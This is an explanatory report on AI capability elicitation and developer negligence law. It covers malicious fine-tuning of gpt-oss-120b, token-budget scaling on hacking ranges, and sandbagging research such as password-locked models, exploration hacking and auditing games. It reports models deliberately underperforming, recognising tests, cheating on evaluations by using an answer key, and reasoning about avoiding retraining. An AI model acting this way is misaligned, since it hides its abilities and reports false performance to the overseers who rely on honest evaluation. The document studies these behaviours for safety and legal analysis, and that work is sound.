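In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own computers and retrain it. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing such a model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

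They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

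The version retrained for biology improved substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

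The hacking version's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Other methods, such as training the model on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four percentage points. Every version scored zero in five simulated networks unless it had hints. Removing refusals gained nothing because the released model had never refused the hacking tasks, which explains much of the contrast with biology.

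Wallace and colleagues list several ways their elicitation may have fallen short. Their training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolding was basic. The model often misjudged time limits or abandoned promising approaches too soon. They regarded these errors as weaknesses in its general ability to act as an agent, which persisted despite extensive training. Under METR's rule of thumb, though, a habit of giving up early may be a spurious failure that better scaffolding might have fixed. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability in either field, the company's threshold for a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. That conclusion may not hold if attackers later find better methods than OpenAI used in 2025.

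### The effect of a larger budget

None of these studies gave a model tens of millions of tokens for one task. Until late 2025 that seemed to matter little, because most models stopped making progress long before they had used that many. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026 after a study with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

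AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, a model that solved 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gained four points per doubling would solve about 37% with 50 million. The average run at the full budget cost around $10. At that price, the warehouse developer could have run each of its forty exercises five times for about $2,000.

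AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as time horizons on hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate rather than METR's 50%. The best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a human 12 hours, as AISI notes elsewhere. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

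Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. A small budget also makes models' progress look slower. Over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

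In other subjects the gap varies a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budgets for five tests with much larger ones, and averaged the gains across six models:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
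| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests show small gains mainly because testers already give them large budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can when running a program or trying to break into a computer. The mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

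Some of these gains depended on information that a real user might lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. Someone who wants advice on a question they can't answer themselves can't provide that feedback, though a hacker usually can, because a successful break-in is obvious.

Generating more tokens doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, finds that the gains from extra tokens level off in models of every generation. Making up for a tenfold reduction in training computation would take about 25 times as much computation when running the model.

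### Why a later score may be higher

If a model does better on a test today than it did before release, a plaintiff can correctly call the difference an elicitation gap only if the model and the test are unchanged. Otherwise, some or all of the improvement may come from a newer version of the model or an easier test.

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, shows how easy it is to confuse these causes. It imitates a company that does sensitive research. A model starts without a password and has to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Unlike The Last Ones, the network has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra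 in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

All three models attempted the same network. If AISI elicited them equally well, the rise from no successes to all successes shows improvement between models and isn't evidence that earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol missed something. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large but less extreme difference between two of these models. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on its easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones. A single long task scored only as pass or fail can make progress look more sudden than it is.

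In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra involved a different network as well as a different model, so comparing the two sets of results would not separate the effects of these changes.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended because a router was set up incorrectly, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The mistake let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and no person or AI system was responding to the attacks.

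Twelve successes in twelve runs therefore show what GPT-6.2 Astra can do on a network with that mistake. Nobody knows how often it would have succeeded without the extra access. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, the mistake can't explain why only the newer models got in. Real networks contain such mistakes too, so a court shouldn't dismiss the result. But a lawyer would be wrong to describe it as a break-in from outside a correctly configured network.

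The same results suggest how much testers would have missed with weaker elicitation. Zorz gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. If AISI had kept the 50 million token limit from its earlier tests, at least half of the successful runs would have failed. One run cost only about $50, or about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped even that run about a ninth of the way through. A tester using that limit would probably have reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could not break into the network.

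Results reported under the same model name can also come from different versions of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in development) completed The Last Ones six times in ten, up from three for the earlier checkpoint. A reader who saw only the name might attribute the improvement to better elicitation. It may also be due to chance, since a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time if both versions had the same true success rate.

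### Have released models outperformed their evaluations?

In a clear example of weak elicitation, a developer would test for an ability before release and report a low result, and a later test would get a much better result from the same model on the same tasks. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) reports that people have drawn out previously hidden abilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. But this doesn't establish that the developers had tested for those abilities and reported them missing.

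AISI's work on token budgets comes closest, because it found the same models far more capable with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. But the low estimates were AISI's own, and AISI had warned they might be too low. GPT-4o's lower safety score in longer conversations, which the Raines cite, doesn't qualify either, because it measured the model's propensity, not its capability, and the test had changed.

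In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Riegler and colleagues recount, Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. What outsiders had found after release was in dispute. Anthropic replied that the flaws looked simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the outsiders had found a way around the safeguards rather than a capability that Anthropic had missed.

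The opposite has happened at least once. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. AISI's December results support that rating.

None of these is a clear example of a developer's evaluation that was later shown to have underestimated a model's capabilities. But that is weak evidence that such underestimates are rare, because outside a lawsuit few people have a reason to rerun old tests on an old model.

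### Why open weights widen the gap

After the June directive, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, and restored access once government researchers had tested the safeguards. A developer that has published a model's weights can't disable copies that people have already downloaded, add safeguards to them, or see how people use them. So its evaluation has to allow for every method that anyone invents while the model remains in use.

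Better scaffolding alone can greatly improve what a model achieves. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a program that automatically redesigns the software around a model. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. The work used 192 specialised processors for a week. At $3 an hour per processor, that would cost about $97,000, less than a tenth of the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker. AgentFlow used a different model, so its success doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss-120b. But Wallace and colleagues had named more elaborate scaffolding as one of the improvements they hadn't tried.

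Training an older model on a newer model's outputs can also improve it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a small model on a larger model's explanations improved it about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. An attacker with access to the larger model might use it directly, unless it refuses or its developer monitors its use. A retrained small model on the attacker's own computer doesn't refuse, and the developer can't monitor it.

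How much this gap matters also depends on which other models are available. If a stronger open-weight model appears six months later, most attackers will probably switch to it, and undiscovered abilities in the old one will matter less. OpenAI gave weight to such comparisons and concluded that gpt-oss-120b added little to the danger from existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues point out that comparisons alone are not enough, because a series of releases could each add a little and together produce a very dangerous model.

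### What a competent evaluator could have expected

At the end of 2023, an evaluator who had tested a bare model should have expected tools and prompts to help as much as a severalfold increase in training, but nobody could reliably predict the gain in percentage points on a new test. In 2024, after METR's work on GPT-4, an evaluator who had tested a finished model with ordinary tools could reasonably have expected to underestimate its capabilities by a modest amount. If the developer still had most of its fine-tuning to do, a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points would not have been surprising.

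OpenAI's 2025 tests support a similar expectation for hacking, where none of the extra methods added more than four points. They also show why evaluators should not have relied on a margin of that size when a model refused to answer. A model capable of outscoring experts can score zero if it refuses, so adding four points would still have badly understated its ability.

By March 2026, AISI had published evidence that a few million tokens were not enough to test hacking skills, so evaluators could no longer assume they were. By the middle of the year, its estimates of the best models' time horizons differed by a factor of seven between small and large token budgets. In mathematics and expert knowledge, a reasonable guess was that testing a model at the usual limits understated its score by about 12 points. For medical questions like those in HealthBench, the best guess was close to zero.

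An evaluator could also see from its own results, without waiting for published research, that a model's score was still rising when testing stopped. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as nearly level if it rises by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. An evaluator that sees such a rise knows that its final score is too low, even if it can't tell by how much.

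Nobody could have predicted the next model's abilities from these figures. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But experts can badly underestimate the next model and still know that a test of the current one was too weak. If the warehouse developer released its model in late 2026, it had ample reason to expect that three out of forty was far too low, though it would have needed a better test to find out whether the right figure was fifteen or twenty-five.

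## Can a model hide its abilities from its testers?

A larger budget and better scaffolding raise a score only if the model uses them. Suppose the warehouse developer had given its model a command line, hundreds of attempts and 50 million tokens for each exercise, and the model had still solved only three of the forty. That result would suggest that the model is bad at hacking, but the model might have been able to solve twenty-five and held back.

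### Why a capable model might score badly

Many failures involve no deception. The model makes a mistake or openly refuses to help with hacking. Testers can see a refusal and correct for it. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with because the answer looks like an honest attempt.

A model may hide its abilities because someone trained it to underperform. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this with Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. A developer can also cause this by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only conceal it, and that training a model not to refuse may teach it to underperform without saying so.

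A model's own reasoning may also lead it to underperform, even if nobody at the company intended it to. If the model works out that a high score on a hacking test would lead to restrictions or retraining that would obstruct one of its goals, it has a reason to score low.

Models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a 2024 test in which van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily answered the same questions under ordinary instructions. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that van der Weij's group also found that models could aim for an accuracy level set in the prompt, and that fine-tuning could make them imitate weaker models more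 closely. These results do not show that models tend to sandbag unasked.

### Password-locked models

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the method was weak or the ability was never there. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They fine-tune a capable model to give capable answers when the prompt contains a secret password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The resulting "password-locked" model looks weak to anyone who doesn't know the password.

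The researchers can measure the hidden ability by using the password, and then try to recover it without the password. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it, and elicitation raises the score without the password to 55%. Elicitation has then recovered (55 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 90%, of the hidden ability. Nobody could calculate this for an ordinary model, because its full ability, the 60% in this example, would be unknown.

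Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about seven billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. They then fine-tuned the models on correct examples without the password. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

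The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models given examples from a weaker model outperformed that model but often stayed well below their own best, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. The model attempts problems, and the training reinforces whatever succeeds. This recovered most of the programming ability, as long as the locked model sometimes got an answer right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely found a good solution, so the training had little to reinforce.

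### Stronger locks

These early locks were fairly easy to undo. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made a tougher one with circuit breaking, a kind of retraining that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) report in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, largely failed against this lock.

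In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist reinforcement learning. In the version they used, a model answers the same question several times, and the training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in eight is correct, it beats the average and the training reinforces it, but if all eight are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model can therefore keep its low score through the training by reliably avoiding the right answer, a strategy Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking.

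One of their models wrote faulty code whenever a programming task loaded Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It normally passed about 65% of the checks on its code, but only about 20% when Inspect was present. The faulty code ran without errors but contained logical bugs. Reinforcement learning barely improved the model's performance. Another model had a search tool for answering biology questions, and during tests it searched for "biology studies" instead of the virus it was asked about. Its accuracy fell during reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

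Reinforcement learning was less effective on a model that underperformed consistently. Jang and colleagues trained one model to choose wrong answers, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 25% to over 50%. They trained another to pick the shortest option, and its score didn't improve at all, although it followed its rule less reliably.

Training on correct examples undid the resistance in both the programming and biology models. The biology model recovered after 10 training steps, and the most resistant programming model after about 100. The programming examples came from a smaller model, and the researchers kept only the good ones. This suggests that examples from a weaker model can be enough if someone can check them.

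OpenAI's reinforcement learning barely raised gpt-oss-120b's score on hacking tests, and training on a stronger model's solutions added little either. Exploration hacking could explain the first result, but the second makes it more likely that the model lacked the ability.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether testers could tell which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave some of the five odd behaviors to confuse the testers. A blue team of three or four testers then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

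The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The last two columns show how confident it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
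|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | An honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly at first and two by the end. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average. The rules rewarded confident accusations, so the team may have been less sure than these figures suggest.

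Halfway through, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to copy the outputs of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The blue team made the opposite error with Yew, mistaking ordinary incompetence for sandbagging because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. The probes did point to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them, partly because harmless double negatives also set them off.

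Fine-tuning on just one correct example from a test recovered the full hidden ability of either sandbagging model on that test. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from the password, so the training had evidently done more than remove the sandbagging. Honest models sometimes improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A jump after fine-tuning therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that the model was sandbagging.

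Other kinds of training were less useful. Oak didn't improve at hacking after training on examples from other tests. Training the models not to refuse had unlocked hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it didn't work on Cedar or Oak. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing any sandbagging by training on examples of the task they care about, because this worked much better than trying to detect it.

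### Warning signs

Clymer describes three things a developer can check when deciding whether a model is likely to be sandbagging:

- **Scaling trends.** As developers build larger models, scores on many tests improve fairly smoothly. A new model that falls far below the trend on hacking alone may be holding back. However, some abilities improve unpredictably, so a dip may mean nothing.
- **The ability profile.** Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that solves difficult exercises and fails simple ones deserves a closer look.
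- **The ability to reason about sandbagging.** A model that can't think of sandbagging as a strategy is unlikely to use it. Clymer points out that most people would think of it easily if they were prisoners and a warden asked them to show how well they could escape.

Clymer argues that these checks make sandbagging difficult, because underperformance on only a few tasks may stand out, while ordinary training is more likely to correct underperformance on many. The argument is good when testers know what scores to expect. It is weaker for unusual skills, such as fooling a probe, because nobody knows how good a model should be at them.

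Cedar shows how a model can pass the second check by copying a real weaker model, because its results then match that model's ability profile. The third check is much less reassuring than it used to be. Clymer thought the models of the time could not carry out carefully targeted sandbagging, but Jang and colleagues found that released models could already work out how and why to underperform.

Another strong sign of hidden knowledge is a score well below chance. Psychologists look for this when they suspect that a patient is faking memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the same test to AI. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 attempts, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But the small models in that study didn't avoid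 the correct answers when told to underperform, and tended to favour certain answer positions instead. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out hidden knowledge.

### Looking inside the model

Tice and colleagues added random noise to a model's parameters. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it may disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the ability. With the right amount of noise, a small Mistral model that they had told to sandbag on a school science test scored 2.4 times as high as it had without noise. Without that instruction, the same model improved by only 7%. The effect appeared in all fifteen combinations of model and test that they measured repeatedly.

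Adding noise had a much weaker effect on the auditing game's models, which had been trained to sandbag. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, scores rose by about 9% on average where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were performing well. That difference is too small to identify a sandbagger reliably.

Tan and colleagues make a more precise change. They find the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between answering honestly and sandbagging. While the model is sandbagging, they reset its activity along that direction to the honest value. Doing this at a single layer restored the full ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed against circuit breaking at every layer, but another method, inserting the model's stored internal response to the password, worked.

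Both methods would be difficult to use on an unfamiliar model because testers need examples of that model answering honestly, or something that works like its password. Tan and colleagues had these because they had built the locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that results from probes vary between models and that probes carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

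### Can models tell when they are being tested?

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Across random pairs of one test record and one real record, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the test record as more test-like 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 76%. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

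Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes the model answers honestly. A model that hides its hacking skills might also hide its skill at spotting tests.

Models have also shown signs of recognising tests without being prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures from developers. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card,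 where the share rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely did so in its tasks. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely, even if they never mention being tested.

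A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. A propensity test may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

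A model that recognizes a test could use that knowledge to raise or lower its score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model then found the answer key and used it, which would make its score too high as a measure of research skill. A model might also use such knowledge to score lower on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Evidence that a model can recognize tests therefore gives a developer a reason to check for sandbagging, but doesn't establish that any took place.

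### Do released models sandbag unprompted?

*Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment that comes close to showing a model hiding its abilities from its testers. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. They didn't tell it to underperform, but it scored worse than it did without that warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to do badly. However, the researchers had given it both the goal and a reason to underperform in pursuit of that goal.

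Jang and colleagues varied how much they told released models in the prompt. In the most detailed version, they told the model it was in training, encouraged it to think strategically and suggested a way to underperform. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell by up to 58 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 45. When they mentioned little more than the training, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid sharing harmful information.

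Those wrong answers may be the best evidence that released models sandbag without being told to. The motive seems harmless, even admirable, but the answers are a problem for testers because, unlike open refusals, they look like ignorance unless the tester reads the model's reasoning. A helpful-only model should give deliberate wrong answers less often, if its training removed that habit and not just the open refusals.

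In another version of the experiment, 12 models could learn about their training by reading files. An AI model used to classify the responses labeled 23.3% of them as underperformance to avoid being changed by training when the files were most informative, and 17.9% when they were least informative. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack a natural tendency to do this, because many reasoned about their training without acting on it. That may be true of most models, but 17.9% is not negligible. It would be useful to know how often models do this in developers' real tests, where they may also come across files about their training.

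In the best-documented cases of misconduct during tests, models tried to raise their scores rather than lower them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests to get higher scores. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to raise their score on an internal hacking test. Training that rewards success will probably produce this kind of cheating more readily than sandbagging. But a model could cheat on most tests and still sandbag on one where a high score had unwelcome consequences.

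### Is planted sandbagging a fair test?

Nearly all the evidence about removing sandbagging comes from models that researchers had trained or told to sandbag. Real sandbagging might be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a real model's underperformance might depend on its circumstances in complicated ways. Their locked models had also been specially trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover.

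One partial check used very small models trained from scratch with the lock in place, rather than added afterward. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but the total was still small. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't work entirely because the lock was added late. However, the task was a toy problem in which the models applied simple functions to a few digits.

Experiments that prompt a model to sandbag can mislead in another way. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* found that training could stop a model from sandbagging simply because it made the model worse at following the instruction to sandbag. A model that sandbagged without being told to would not rely on such an instruction, so this effect might not stop it. It might also perform fully during the training and resume sandbagging afterwards. Taylor and colleagues accept this possibility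 and advise caution about their own success with fine-tuning.

There are also reasons to think real sandbagging would be easier to catch than Cedar's. Cedar didn't have to decide when to underperform or how to make its mistakes convincing, because the red team had trained those decisions into it. A model that devised its own plan would probably have to reason about it, and a developer might be able to read that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* also notes that in sandbagging, unlike most other forms of misalignment, the model does badly on purpose. Ordinary training rewards good performance, so it works against sandbagging on any task it covers.

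The arguments that hidden abilities are easier to detect are more convincing for the models of 2026 than for later ones, because they assume that models will keep reasoning in readable text and that developers can recognise good answers. The arguments that they are harder to detect mostly concern models that can plan around the training, and Jang and colleagues found much more evidence of models reasoning about doing this than of models doing it.

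### What a developer could find out by late 2026

Suppose the warehouse developer wanted to know whether its model scored three because it was sandbagging. The developer has the model's parameters and can read its reasoning. It could start by having a second AI model search that reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. Jang and colleagues found that such monitors reliably distinguished their sandbagging models from models that were simply less capable. A monitor that saw only the final code and a short explanation also did well, although a model like Cedar might have fooled it.

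The developer could then write correct solutions to a few of the exercises, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and test the copy on the rest. In the published experiments this was the most dependable way to recover a hidden ability, and it takes little data. If the score rose to twenty-five, the developer would know that three was far too low. It might not know whether the model had been sandbagging, had misunderstood the exercises or had learned something from the solutions, but it could still see that the model was dangerous. If the score stayed at three, sandbagging would be a much less likely explanation.

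An outside tester with only chat access could do neither. Even the developer would struggle to elicit a skill that nobody can demonstrate, such as a method of attack that no human has thought of. Reinforcement learning might elicit it if the developer could recognise success, but not if the model never tried the method, because there would be nothing to reinforce. No method published by late 2026 could reliably distinguish such a model from one that lacked the skill.

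## When is too little testing itself a fault?

No developer is negligent for missing an ability that no test could have revealed. More often, a better test existed and the developer didn't run it. Manufacturers were accused of inadequate testing long before AI, and the rules courts made for them are the most likely basis for a claim that a developer should have tested more thoroughly.

### The duty to test

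The best-known American statement of the duty is in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a lung disease caused by breathing asbestos dust, disabled him. He sued eleven manufacturers for failing to warn him, and died of asbestosis and a related cancer before the trial. The six remaining manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. The jury found all six liable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

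The Fifth Circuit expected each manufacturer to have "the knowledge and skill of an expert". At a minimum, a manufacturer must keep up with scientific research, and courts presume that it knows the findings. It must also test its own product rather than wait for outsiders to report a danger, and its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". None of the six manufacturers had ever tested how its insulation affected the people who installed it. The court judged what was foreseeable by what an expert who had done this testing would have known.

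The manufacturers relied on a 1945 study in which researchers surveyed insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis, and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after a worker first breathes the dust. A 1965 survey of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. Much like the warehouse developer who tested in a chat window, the 1945 researchers had looked for the danger where it was unlikely to show up. But they had also warned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases, and the court cited that warning against the manufacturers.

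*Borel* concerned a missing warning, and there were already dozens of articles about asbestos and health by the time Borel started work. A developer whose model has a new kind of ability has a stronger defense, because it has less earlier research to alert it to the danger. Many courts also treat a failure to test as part of a claim about a missing warning or an unsafe design, not as a separate wrong. And because negligence requires an injury, a developer that tests badly owes no compensation if nobody is hurt.

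### Knowing about a method and using it

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argues that a developer can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a commonly used technique, but that a reasonable developer doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. On this view, a new paper on elicitation doesn't by itself create a new obligation, even if courts presume that developers know the published research.

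Even so, a developer may have to take account of a paper's findings before it has to adopt the paper's method. After AISI published its results on larger token budgets in March 2026, a developer that had tested a model's hacking ability with a small token budget could have repeated the test with a larger one. If it couldn't afford to, it could have assumed that the model was better at hacking than the score suggested, and monitored its customers accordingly. It would have been hard to justify publishing the low score without taking AISI's results into account.

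How soon a developer must adopt a testing method depends on the evidence for it, the resources it requires, and whether it suits the model. By late 2026, several groups had recovered hidden abilities by fine-tuning models on a few correct examples. This method requires few resources, so a leading developer would struggle to explain why it hadn't tried it on a dangerous task. But a developer could reasonably wait for further results before relying on importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues had tested only in a narrow setting.

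California has a similar rule for strict liability when a product lacks a warning. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to present evidence of the state of the art, meaning what anyone could have known at the time of sale. The standard is the best scientific knowledge generally recognised at that time. A single paper from the previous month might not meet it, but a result that several laboratories had reproduced probably would.

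### How much does industry custom prove?

Jurors who have never tested an AI model will want to know what other developers do. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failing to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee success.

The classic authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and courts must decide in the end what care requires. He added that the industry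 had no real custom on radios, since "some had them, some did not", and that the companies that thought them necessary were therefore right and the others "too slack".

If some developers test a model's hacking ability with 50 million tokens and others stop at 2.5 million, the warehouse owner's lawyer can make the same argument. The developer's lawyer would answer that radios in 1928 were cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful, while a two-month-old elicitation method may be none of these.

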